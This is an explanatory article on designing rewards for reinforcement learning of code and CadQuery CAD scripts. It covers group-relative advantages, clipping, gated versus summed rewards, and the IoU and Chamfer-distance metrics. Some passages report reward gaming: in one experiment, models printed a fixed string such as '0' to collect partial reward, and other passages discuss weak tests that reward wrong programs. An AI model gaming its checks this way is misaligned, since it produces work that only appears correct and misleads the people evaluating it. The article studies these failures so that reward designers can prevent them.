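# Reward design for reinforcement learning on executable outputs

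## How does a model learn from running its own programs?

Reinforcement learning on executable outputs trains language models to write text that a computer can run. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and a scoring rule turns the result into a number, the reward. Training then makes programs that scored well more probable and those that scored badly less probable. The most familiar case is ordinary code, scored by unit tests, which give a program an input and compare its output with the right answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI trained a reasoning model largely by reinforcement learning and scored its solutions to competition problems this way.

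Computer-aided design (CAD) is a newer case. A script in CadQuery, a Python library, builds a solid part by chaining operations such as drawing a circle, pulling it into a cylinder and cutting a hole. A geometry engine turns the script into a 3D shape. A part can be nearly the right shape, so its score can fall anywhere between zero and one, whereas a program either passes a given unit test or fails it.

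The model being trained is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy.

### What imitation leaves out

The usual way to teach a model a programming language is supervised fine-tuning. It takes pairs of a prompt and a reference script, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make each token of the reference more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token is a word fragment or symbol. The loss for one script is

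−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token and π is the probability the policy gives it.

This loss measures how closely a model copies the reference program, which is a poor measure of whether it builds the right part. In CadQuery, `rect(40, 20).extrude(10)` and `box(40, 20, 10)` make the same block, apart from its position. A model that favours one of them still incurs a high loss when the reference uses the other. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAD-Coder*, say that supervised training struggles to capture this many-to-one relation between programs and shapes. The problem gets worse when the training data come from several sources. Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *cadrille*, found that mixing hand-made CAD models with procedurally generated ones failed to improve their system and could even degrade it. They attribute this to inconsistent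 commands, since the hand-made parts use extruded cuts and symmetric extrusions, which the generator never produced.

A reward computed from the finished solid doesn't depend on which commands built it. It also requires only the target shape, which helps because almost no CAD collection includes CadQuery scripts.

Supervised training is still hard to skip as a first stage. *ConCAD* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) started from a small vision-language model, and 98% of that model's scripts gave no valid solid. A policy that bad would almost never earn a reward to learn from. Guan and colleagues measured what each stage contributed using Chamfer distance, an average squared distance between points on two surfaces, given here in thousandths. Supervised training alone left a mean error of 74.55, and adding reinforcement learning reduced it to 17.34. The median fell only from 0.33 to 0.20, so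 most of the gain came from improving the worst shapes. Their full recipe, which adds worked examples of step-by-step planning, reached a mean of 6.54, but without the main supervised stage the mean was 76.20.

### One training step

Joglekar, Regmi and colleagues (2026), in *Ortho2CAD*, trained a policy to turn engineering drawings into CadQuery scripts. Their training step is about as simple as the method gets:

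1. The policy receives a drawing with front, top and right views of a part, plus a fixed instruction to write the code.
2. It samples eight scripts. Sampling is random, so the scripts usually differ. Together they form a group.
3. The training system runs each script. One that crashes or yields no solid scores zero. Any other scores its intersection over union (IoU) with the target: the volume the two solids share divided by the volume they cover together.
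4. The system subtracts the group's average score from each script's score. The difference is the script's advantage.
5. One update to the weights makes the above-average scripts more probable and the below-average ones less so. The system then throws the group away and samples the next one from the updated policy.

Zhai and colleagues run every script in an isolated subprocess with a strict time limit, because a sampled script can crash or loop forever.

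Joglekar and colleagues made two passes over the training parts, which took 100 hours on four H100 processors. On 100 test parts from the same collection, mean IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.56, and every script ran. On a collection the policy had never seen, it rose from 0.35 to 0.52. On the collection used in the supervised stage, it fell from 0.79 to 0.78, which could be noise with 100 parts. Mean IoU remained low, at 0.30, on drawings with hand-placed dimensions, so the policy had learned more about one style of drawing than about drawings in general.

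### Why a single number is enough

In supervised training, the loss varies smoothly with the weights, so the training system can compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights reduces the loss fastest. There is no such gradient between a script and the solid it produces. No script lies halfway between `extrude` and `cut`, and neither the Python interpreter nor the geometry engine supplies a derivative of the shape with respect to the text.

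The way round this is to differentiate the probabilities and leave the program alone. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(x, y)

where θ stands for the weights, y runs over all possible scripts and R(x, y) is the reward. For a given script, R is just a number; only π depends on θ. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient becomes

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

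This is an average over scripts drawn from the policy, so a few samples give an estimate. The formula is the policy gradient, and the basic algorithm built on it is REINFORCE. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the general version, in which an environment responds after every action. The environment's terms drop out there too, because they do not depend on the weights. A test suite, a CAD engine or a second model can therefore supply R without changing the mathematics.

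Credit assignment is coarse because a script's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and every token gets the same multiplier. If a forty-line script is penalized for one wrong diameter, the correct lines are penalized too. Their probabilities recover only over many samples, because correct lines also appear in scripts that score well. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue for accepting this and treating the whole output as one action, because the reward arrives only at the end.

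### From rewards to advantages

Weighting each sampled script's gradient by its raw reward makes the gradient estimate noisy. If every reward is positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled script, and the policy improves only because better scripts are pushed harder. Subtracting a good baseline from the reward reduces the noise considerably. Any baseline b that does not depend on the sampled script leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and so E[b ∇log π] = 0.

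Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that network and uses the group's own rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, G is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. Suppose a policy samples four scripts for one drawing. Two crash and get 0, one builds a rough version of the part and gets 0.4, and one builds a close match and gets 0.8. The mean is 0.3. The squared deviations are 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.11, so the standard deviation is about 0.33.

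| Script | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | −0.30 | −0.90 | −0.40 |
| Crashes | 0 | −0.30 | −0.90 | −0.40 |
| Rough shape | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Close match | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.51 | 0.67 |

Training makes the script that produced the rough shape slightly more likely because it scored above the group's average. If the other three scripts had all scored 0.8, the same script would have had a negative advantage.

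The last column uses the leave-one-out baseline, which compares each script's reward with the average reward of the others. For the best script, that average is 0.4 / 3, or 0.13. Leaving the script out keeps its baseline independent of it, which makes the gradient estimate unbiased. In practice, this differs little from subtracting the group mean, because the leave-one-out figures are just the mean-subtracted ones multiplied by G / (G − 1), here 4/3.

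Dividing by the standard deviation has larger effects. It removes the scale of the rewards, so a group with rewards of 0, 0, 0.04 and 0.08 gets the same advantages as the group above, even though none of its scripts is good. With pass-or-fail rewards, it also gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all pass. A single success among sixteen rollouts gets an advantage of 3.9, while each success gets 1.0 when half the group passes. Without the division, those figures are 0.94 and 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as a trade-off, since the extra weight is a bias but a rare success on a hard problem may be especially useful to learn from. In CAD, Joglekar and colleagues and Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues only subtract the mean, while Zhai and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation.

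If all the rewards in a group are equal, each reward minus the mean is zero, and so is every advantage. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The rewards then contribute nothing to the update, whether all four scripts were perfect or all four crashed. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the only gradient left comes from the KL penalty described below. Some systems, such as the stepwise CAD model in *CADENA* (2026), discard groups whose rewards barely vary.

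### Limits on the update

Sampling and running programs is expensive, so many systems take several updates from one batch of rollouts. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, which means the last batch came from a policy fifteen updates out of date. The correction for this is the probability ratio,

ρ = π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

which compares how likely the current policy is to write a script with how likely the policy that sampled it was. The ratio starts at 1 and multiplies the advantage. Many implementations compute it token by token.

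Left alone, the ratio can drift far from 1 and produce destructively large updates. Clipping limits this by maximising

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and the best script from the table. As updates raise its probability, its term grows until the ratio reaches 1.2, then stays flat at 1.2 × 1.51 = 1.81, and the script stops contributing. A crashed script stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum makes the limit one-sided. If other updates have dragged the good script's ratio down to 0.7, its gradient remains active and pulls the probability back up.

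How much clipping matters depends on the training set-up. With a single update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this set-up in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* so that they could compare reward designs without interference from clipping. Ahmadian and colleagues, training on human preferences, found that clipping affected under 5% of the loss in an average batch and that removing it made no meaningful difference. DeepSeek-AI found the clipping limit important because a low limit removed the gradient from many tokens and hurt performance, while a high one risked instability. It used a very loose limit, with ε set to 10, in its first reinforcement-learning stage.

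The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts over a longer stretch of training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The full GRPO objective averages the clipped terms over the group and subtracts β times this divergence. Guan and colleagues and DeepSeek-AI both set β to 0.001. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

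The case for the penalty is strongest when the reward is a learned model of human preferences. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial in this setting because outputs lose coherence without it. Many training recipes with automatically checkable rewards now omit it, including those of Li and colleagues and Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues.

### Measuring progress, and what the reward contains

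For code, the standard measure of success is pass@k: the probability that at least one of k independently sampled programs passes every test. To estimate it, evaluators sample n programs, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n include no success. If 2 programs out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. Pass@1 describes what a user gets from one attempt, and pass@k at large k is closer to a measure of whether the policy can find a solution at all.

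Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues describe an earlier CAD system, CAD-Recode, whose IoU on one difficult collection rose from 60% to 74% when it sampled ten scripts per input and kept the best. The share of invalid outputs fell from almost 10% to under 0.5%, but sampling took ten times as much computation. The model could evidently write good scripts already, and Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning to get similar gains from a single sample.

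*From Intent to Execution* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases its CAD reward on three things: whether the script runs, how closely the resulting solid matches the target, and whether an external evaluator, the language model GPT-4o, judges that the script fits the request. The last two count only if the script runs. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards for ordinary software into similar families: results from tools such as compilers and tests, comparisons with a reference, and learned evaluators.

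Niu and colleagues also had to deal with two recurring difficulties in this kind of training. Feedback is often sparse, with nearly all rollouts earning the same reward, usually zero, so many groups contain no reward differences to learn from. Some rollouts also hit the length limit before the script is finished, so a low score may reflect the cut-off more than the design.

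## How is a reward built from running a program?

The training system scores a program with a series of checks, each of which makes sense only if the program passed the one before it.

1. The output parses. The system extracts the code from the model's answer, and the interpreter or compiler reads it. A missing bracket ends the process here.
2. The program runs. Code that parses can still crash, for instance by calling a function that doesn't exist. The prompt that Guan and colleagues use warns the model off `.scale()`, a method that CadQuery's workplanes lack.
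3. It finishes in time. The system stops programs that loop forever, along with any that are merely slow.
4. It yields a usable result. A CAD script can run without an error and build no solid, and a solution to a coding problem can run and print nothing.
5. The result is right. It passes the unit tests or, in CAD, matches the target shape.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal reward function for ordinary code. The function writes the program and its tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A nearly correct program therefore scores 0, as does one with a syntax error or an infinite loop. The textbook presents this as a simplified teaching example, since real training also requires a hardened sandbox, limits on memory and other resources, and blocked network access.

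Much of reward design is about what to do with programs that get only part of the way.

### From graded penalties to all or nothing

*CodeRL* (2022), an early system for training language models on unit tests, gave a program −1 if it failed to compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1 if it passed them all. It then subtracted a baseline, the score of the program the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. If that program crashed, a sampled program that ran but failed a test received −0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.3, so the model could learn from imperfect programs.

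CodeRL also tried to locate the fault within a program, since a single score doesn't show where a stray space has broken Python code. A second network, the critic, learned to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have. Its predictions at each token set how strongly that token counted in the update. *RLTF* (2023) instead used the error messages to sort Python errors into types. For an error such as an out-of-range index, it could penalise the line responsible. A timeout counted against the whole program.

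PPOCoder, the system in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), kept CodeRL's four grades and added two measures of similarity to a reference program. One compares syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest, and the other compares data-flow graphs, which record how variables depend on one another. These terms made the reward less sparse but, like imitation, they penalise a correct program that is written differently from the reference.

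In one of PPOCoder's tasks, the model had to complete the last 25 tokens of Python functions. The task had no unit tests, so the execution part of the reward was +1 for code that compiled and −1 for code that didn't. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52% to 98%, but they remained only about as similar to the original code as other models' completions. The policy had learned to write code that compiles, which is a much weaker achievement than writing code that works.

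The usual reward today is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues describe this as the conventional choice. DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model that Luo, Tan and colleagues trained on 24,000 coding problems, is a typical example. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a program earned the reward only if it passed a problem's 15 hardest tests, judged by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds.

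Graded scores work poorly with GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between small and large improvements. Suppose three programs in a group of four fail to compile and the fourth runs but fails its tests. With CodeRL's grades, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and −0.3, and the fourth program gets an advantage of 1.73. If the fourth program had passed every test instead, its advantage would be the same. Training therefore reinforces a program that runs but fails its tests as strongly as one that solves the problem.

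*Agnostics* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small model learning the programming language Lua got a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran cleanly but printed the wrong output, and 1 for a program that passed every test. The total reward from programs with wrong output grew faster than the total from programs that passed. Many of the programs ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". The resulting models did worse than the comparison model on two sets of Lua problems.

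Some systems still use graded rewards. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) reused CodeRL's four values unchanged, and *SecureCodeRL* (2026) has a finer scale that starts from zero. The argument for the finer scale is that many failures in that project were crashes or programs that printed nothing, which a binary reward treats the same as near misses.

| Outcome | *CodeRL* | *SecureCodeRL* | All tests must pass |
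|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't parse or compile | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Runs, prints nothing | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Prints, fails every test | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Prints, passes half the tests | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Passes every test | +1 | 1 | 1 |

The SecureCodeRL scale gives any program that prints something at least 60% of the maximum reward, so the incentive that went wrong in *Agnostics* is three times as large here. Rewarding only the fraction of tests passed is a more cautious compromise, but it did not reliably beat the binary reward in Li and colleagues' experiments.

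### Gates and sums

A CAD reward has to combine the execution checks with a score for the shape, and often with other terms. The main choice is whether to multiply them or add them.

CAD-RL, the system that Niu and colleagues built, multiplies:

R = R_exec × (λ_geom R_geom + λ_eval R_eval)

R_exec is 1 if the script runs without an error and 0 otherwise, so the other two terms count only when it is 1. R_geom is the IoU, R_eval is GPT-4o's score, and the two λs are weights.

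CAD-Coder, from Guan and colleagues, adds:

R = λ_geo R_geo + λ_fmt R_fmt

Here R_geo falls from 1 towards 0 as the Chamfer distance grows, and it is 0 if the script crashes. R_fmt is 1 if the answer has a marked reasoning section and a marked block of Python code. A pattern-matching rule checks only for the markers, so a correctly formatted answer still gets an R_fmt of 1 if its script crashes.

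The four scripts from the earlier worked example show the difference. Suppose that one of the two crashing scripts lacks the reasoning section and that the other three answers are well formatted. For simplicity, both systems give the working scripts the same geometry scores. The invented weights are 0.5 and 0.5 for the product, and 0.8 for geometry and 0.2 for format in the sum.

| Script | Format | Geometry | Evaluator | Gated product | Sum |
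|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crashes | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B: crashes, no reasoning section | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C: rough shape | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| D: close match | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The evaluator can give script A a decent score because it judges the code, and code that looks sensible can still crash. Without the gate, A's reward in the first system would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, close to the 0.40 for a script that builds a real part.

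In this group, the sum does little harm. Script A's GRPO advantage is −0.60, compared with −0.90 under the gate, so training still makes it less likely. The sum does more harm when every script crashes. If three of the four scripts are well formatted, the sum gives rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The three well-formatted scripts each get an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces them even though they don't run. Under the gate, all four score 0 and the group has no effect. An additive format term can therefore teach format to a policy that lacks it, but it also rewards crashing scripts on the hardest prompts, where every script in a group is most likely to crash.

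CAD-RL's gate checks whether Python raises an error, so a script that runs without building a solid passes. The script's IoU would be zero, but the evaluator's score would still count toward its reward. Joglekar and colleagues avoid this by giving zero reward to any script that yields no solid.

For software in general, Masud and colleagues recommend gating or filtering over weighted sums that let a good score on a secondary measure make up for failed execution. Fixed weighted sums were common in the work they surveyed, and they ask researchers to report how sensitive their results are to the weights. The argument for gates is sound, but it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on experiments. Neither CAD-RL nor CAD-Coder directly compares a gate with a sum while holding everything else fixed.

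### What these rewards achieved in CAD

Niu and colleagues compared their policy before and after reinforcement learning, using prompts written either as everyday descriptions or as structured specifications like an engineer's. Chamfer distances are in thousandths.

| Prompt | Stage | IoU | Mean Chamfer distance | Scripts that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Before | 63.9% | 63.36 | 94.66% |
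| Natural language | After | 72.3% | 33.68 | 99.63% |
| Structured | Before | 64.5% | 44.70 | 94.84% |
| Structured | After | 78.7% | 15.21 | 98.83% |

Nearly every script ran by the end, but that explains only part of the gain in accuracy. On natural-language prompts, about five more scripts in every hundred ran. Even if failed scripts had counted as zero overlap, five more parts of average quality per hundred would add less than four points of IoU. The actual gain was 8.4 points, so the rest must have come from better shapes.

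These figures measure the whole reinforcement-learning stage. Besides adding the new reward, Niu and colleagues loosened the clipping limits, gave extra weight to tokens such as dimensions, and excluded truncated outputs from the update. The results show that the combination works, but not how much the gate or the evaluator contributed.

Guan and colleagues tested removing the format term, leaving Chamfer distance as the only reward and keeping everything else the same. After about 200 steps, the policy began to write invalid CadQuery. Scripts that didn't run produced no shape to measure, so the reward calculation kept failing and training stopped early. With both terms, the finished system had an invalid rate of 1.45%.

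Guan and colleagues conclude that a geometric reward needs to be combined with other terms. The result is a little puzzling because the format term doesn't check whether the code runs, and their geometry term already gives zero to code that crashes. The format term may have helped indirectly by keeping answers in a form that let the system extract the code. The result may also reflect bad luck in this one run. Either way, when every script in a group crashes, the policy has no reward differences to learn from, so the failure tends to persist.

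Wang, Zhang and Du (2025), in *GACO-CAD*, used a sum whose weights change during training. Their model writes CadQuery from a single image, and they wanted scripts that were short as well as accurate, since engineers have to edit them. The weights move in a straight line from the first step to the last:

| Term | Weight at start | Weight at end |
|---|---|---|
| Validity: the script runs | 0.2 | 0.1 |
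| IoU with the target | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Length | 0 | 0.4 |

The length term mostly compares scripts that are already good. If a script's IoU is at least 0.8, the term is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − L / L_max) × IoU

where L is its length in tokens and L_max is the longest length in the comparison. Scripts with an IoU of 0.4 or less lose some of the neutral value of 0.5 if they are shorter than 110 tokens, which discourages the policy from giving up early. All other scripts get 0.5.

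By the end of training, the bonus for brevity is large enough that a script a fifth shorter than another gets the same reward with an IoU of 0.90 as the longer one gets with 0.97. If a crash counts as zero IoU, a crashed script of 110 tokens or more also still receives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 at that stage, which is twice the reward for validity.

Neither problem showed up in the results. Compared with a run that had no length term, average length fell from 97.5 to 93.1 tokens, while IoU went from 86.50% to 86.49% and the invalid rate from 0.66% to 0.67%. Starting from a model with supervised training on a million examples probably helped. Only about 1% of that model's scripts were invalid, so groups made up entirely of crashes must have been rare. A sum with the same weights could harm a weaker policy more.

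Strong supervised training also leaves less for reinforcement learning to improve. A student project at Stanford trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write parts in build123d, another Python CAD library. Its reward was −1 for an invalid program and almost nothing for a part whose volume was off by more than 5%. Parts within that limit earned a topology reward, which compares features such as surface types and the number of through-holes with those of the target. On 256 test prompts, supervised training raised the share of programs that ran from zero to 88.3%, and GRPO raised it only to 89.5%. With GRPO, the average topology reward fell from 0.884 to 0.869, and the average volume error rose from 4.8% to 5.6%.

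Much of this fall in accuracy may come from how the average is computed, rather than from a trade of accuracy for validity. The average covers only programs that produced a measurable part, and after GRPO the model produced valid shapes for four prompts on which the earlier model had produced none. Parts from these prompts are likely to be poor, which would lower the average. On the prompts that both models could handle, the topology reward fell by 0.004, which is indistinguishable from no change. So GRPO made a few more programs valid and had no clear effect on accuracy.

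### When the runner is wrong

All these designs assume that the run classifies the program correctly, but a wrong program can earn the reward (a false positive) and a correct one can fail to earn it (a false negative).

False positives mostly come from weak tests. MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and a program can pass them all and still fail on an empty list or a negative number. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public collections used to train coding models, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

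False negatives have more varied causes. A test may contain a mistake, or a program may need a library version that the sandbox lacks. A correct program may also exceed the time limit, which training systems have good reason to keep short because checking many programs is slow. In tests by *Code-R1*, an open-source project for training coding models, standard containers ran about 20 Python programs a second on 192 processor cores. Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 programs for each update, and checking them at that rate would take about 51 seconds.

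Luo and colleagues found that flawed or missing tests destabilised training, and kept only problems whose official solution passes every test. This check catches tests that reject correct programs but not weak tests, since a correct solution passes those too.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies, concludes that the kind of reward errors matters more than their rate, since random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

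The most encouraging figures are for random errors in the test results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP with deliberately corrupted test results. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they inverted every result in its group with a fixed probability. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the final score was within one percentage point of clean training. At 30%, it was about two points lower, and from 40% the drop was large. The uncertainty is wider than these differences, with a 95% interval at 20% that runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

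The mathematics explains why so much corruption does so little harm. Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, the average update still has the right direction and 60% of its strength, and the signal disappears only at p = 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies the same question for GRPO using a more general quantity, the share of correct programs that the checker accepts minus the share of incorrect programs that it accepts. According to Plesner and colleagues' summary, the paper predicts that noise mainly affects the speed of learning as long as the checker remains informative.

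Inverting whole groups is mild noise, however. If all eight programs in a group fail, inversion makes them all pass, and the advantages are still zero. When errors affect individual programs, one of the eight may pass by mistake, and GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65. Plesner and colleagues' results are consistent with this. At an error rate of 10%, the final score was 0.883 with whole groups inverted and 0.863 with individual programs inverted, compared with 0.884 for clean training, though the 0.863 comes from only two runs.

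Real errors also tend to repeat. A faulty test rejects the same correct program every time, so the error doesn't average out. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong reference answers in training data. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with measurable losses at 20% to 30%. When half the answers were wrong, several modified training algorithms still trailed ordinary GRPO trained on clean data by 3.1 to 7.3%.

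Zhang studied the repeated errors that occur naturally in code. One set of models trained on MBPP's original tests, and another trained on a much larger set, with about 105 extra tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected and found that 48% were definitely wrong. Yet on new problems, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.2 points higher, and the data rule out an average gap of more than about 0.75 points.

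The direction of the error could plausibly explain why these results differ. A weak test rewards some wrong programs but still rewards the right ones, while a wrong reference answer rewards a mistake and rejects the correct solution, so the policy has nothing good to learn from on that problem. However, the two experiments also used different tasks, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of error directly in code.

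Zhang's finding is also limited to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and 400 training steps. The share of rewarded wrong programs stayed flat throughout the main run, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to seek out weak tests. A stronger policy or a longer run might give different results.

Finding weak tests in advance takes fairly little compute. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with higher counts tended to produce more false rewards later, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could use this count to decide which tasks need better tests before starting reinforcement learning.

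## How is the geometric accuracy of a generated shape scored?

After a CAD script runs and produces a solid, the training system still has to measure how close that solid is to the target. Nearly every CAD reward uses one of two metrics for this.

IoU compares volumes. If A is the generated solid, B is the target and V stands for volume,

IoU = V(A ∩ B) / V(A ∪ B)

The score is 1 for identical solids and 0 for solids that share no volume. A geometry engine can compute the intersection exactly. Methods that need less computation estimate it by dividing space into small cubes (voxels) or scattering random points, then counting how many fall inside both solids.

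Chamfer distance compares surfaces. The system samples a set of points P on the generated surface and a set Q on the target surface, and computes

CD = (1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} min_{q∈Q} ‖p − q‖² + (1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} min_{p∈P} ‖q − p‖²

The first term grows when the generated shape has surface where the target has none, and the second grows when it lacks surface that the target has. A score of zero means a perfect match, and there is no upper limit.

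A cube with sides of length 1 and a copy shifted by 0.1 along one axis share a volume of 0.9 and together cover 1.1, so their IoU is 0.82. The Chamfer distance here adds the mean squared distance from each cube's surface to the other's. The first cube's trailing face is 0.1 outside the copy, so its mean squared distance is 0.01. The leading face is 0.1 inside the copy, but points near its edges are closer to the copy's side faces, which lowers the mean to 0.0075. The four side faces coincide with the copy's except for a strip 0.1 wide, and average about 0.0003 each. The average over all six faces is 0.0031. By symmetry, the average from the copy to the first cube is the same, so the Chamfer distance is about 0.0063.

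Chamfer distances from different papers are hard to compare because a squared distance quadruples when the part doubles in size, and because papers use different formulas. *StepCAD* (2026) halves the sum, which would give the shifted cube a distance of 0.0031. *CADFit* (2026) halves the sum and leaves the distances unsquared, which would give 0.034, or 0.067 after it scales the target to a box two units wide. Guan and colleagues declined to compare their results with two similar systems because the published figures differed by an order of magnitude and their normalisation was unclear.

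### What each measure misses

The table gives both measures for five faults. The figures are calculated from exact surfaces, without sampling or alignment, and lengths are in units of the cube's side.

| Target | Generated shape | IoU | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | The same cube, shifted by 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.0063 |
| Plate 0.02 thick | The same plate, shifted by its own thickness | 0 | 0.0004 |
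| Cube with a closed central cavity of side 0.3 | Solid cube | 0.97 | 0.0101 |
| Cube | The same cube, plus a speck of side 0.05 two units away | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| Cylinder as wide as it is tall | 24-sided prism that just fits inside | 0.99 | 0.00001 |

IoU heavily penalizes small position errors in thin walls. A plate that misses by its own thickness shares no volume with the target and scores zero, the same as a plate far away, so the reward gives the policy no credit for being nearly right. The Chamfer distance for the same error is close to perfect. A script for a thin bracket or housing can therefore score very badly on one measure and very well on the other.

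The two metrics disagree in the opposite direction when the cavity is filled in. IoU falls by only 0.03 because the cavity holds little volume. But the cavity accounts for 8% of the target's surface, and none of the generated surface is nearby, so the Chamfer distance is worse than for the shifted cube. The Chamfer distance reflects this error only if enough sampled points land inside the cavity. Guan and colleagues list very thin structures and internal cavities among their system's failures, and suggest that sparse sampling left errors there unpenalized.

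Because the distances are squared, the speck raises the Chamfer distance more than moving the whole cube does, even though it makes up only 0.25% of the generated surface. One remedy is to count the points that are close enough and treat each of the others as one miss, however far away it is. *CADBench* (2026), a benchmark for CAD program generation, includes a measure of this kind, which is the share of points on each surface that have a neighbour on the other surface within 1% of the bounding box's diagonal.

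Neither measure penalizes the prism. *CADENA* treats this as the main weakness of both, because people recover CAD programs in order to edit them. An engineer can widen a cylinder by changing one number, its diameter, but the prism has no such parameter. Zhai and colleagues similarly complain that relations such as two holes sharing an axis can break while IoU stays high.

IoU also requires both shapes to enclose a definite volume. Many scans and older files contain meshes with gaps, which don't, so their IoU is undefined. Chamfer distance still works because it needs only points on a surface. The choice of which parts to exclude from an average IoU can affect the score more than the choice of model. On MCB, a collection of real mechanical parts, *CADENA* reports that the average IoU of the earlier system cadrille rose from 47.6% to 67.0% when the average covered only parts whose target and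 prediction were both proper solids. The published protocol also excluded parts with an undefined IoU, but not the same ones.

### From a distance to a reward

IoU already runs from 0 to 1, so it can serve as a reward unchanged. A Chamfer distance has to go through a function that turns small distances into high rewards. CAD-Coder, the system from Guan and colleagues, uses a straight line between two thresholds:

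- R = 1 if CD is below 0.00001
- R = 1 − 0.99 × (CD − 0.00001) / (0.5 − 0.00001) between the thresholds, which reaches 0.01 at CD = 0.5
- R = 0 if CD is above 0.5 or the script crashes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation*, use a steeper line for their system FutureCAD, with a single threshold t:

R = 1 − min(CD, t) / t, with t = 0.2

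A crash again scores zero. Yan, He and colleagues (2026), in *RA-CAD*, use an exponential:

R = exp(−γ CD), with γ = 1

This never reaches zero, so even a terrible shape scores more than a program that crashes. The next table shows all three maps applied to the same summed, squared distance for cubes shifted by different amounts.

| Shift | IoU | Chamfer distance | CAD-Coder | FutureCAD | RA-CAD |
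|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.00007 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.818 | 0.0063 | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.994 |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.0242 | 0.952 | 0.879 | 0.976 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.1528 | 0.698 | 0.236 | 0.858 |

CAD-Coder's mapping from distance to reward gives 0.99 to a cube that is out of place by a tenth of its width. The reward drops below 0.97 only when the offset exceeds about a sixth of the width, so most good models score in the top few hundredths of the scale. The median distance was 0.00033 after supervised training alone, for a reward of 0.9994, and 0.00017 for the finished system, for a reward of 0.9997.

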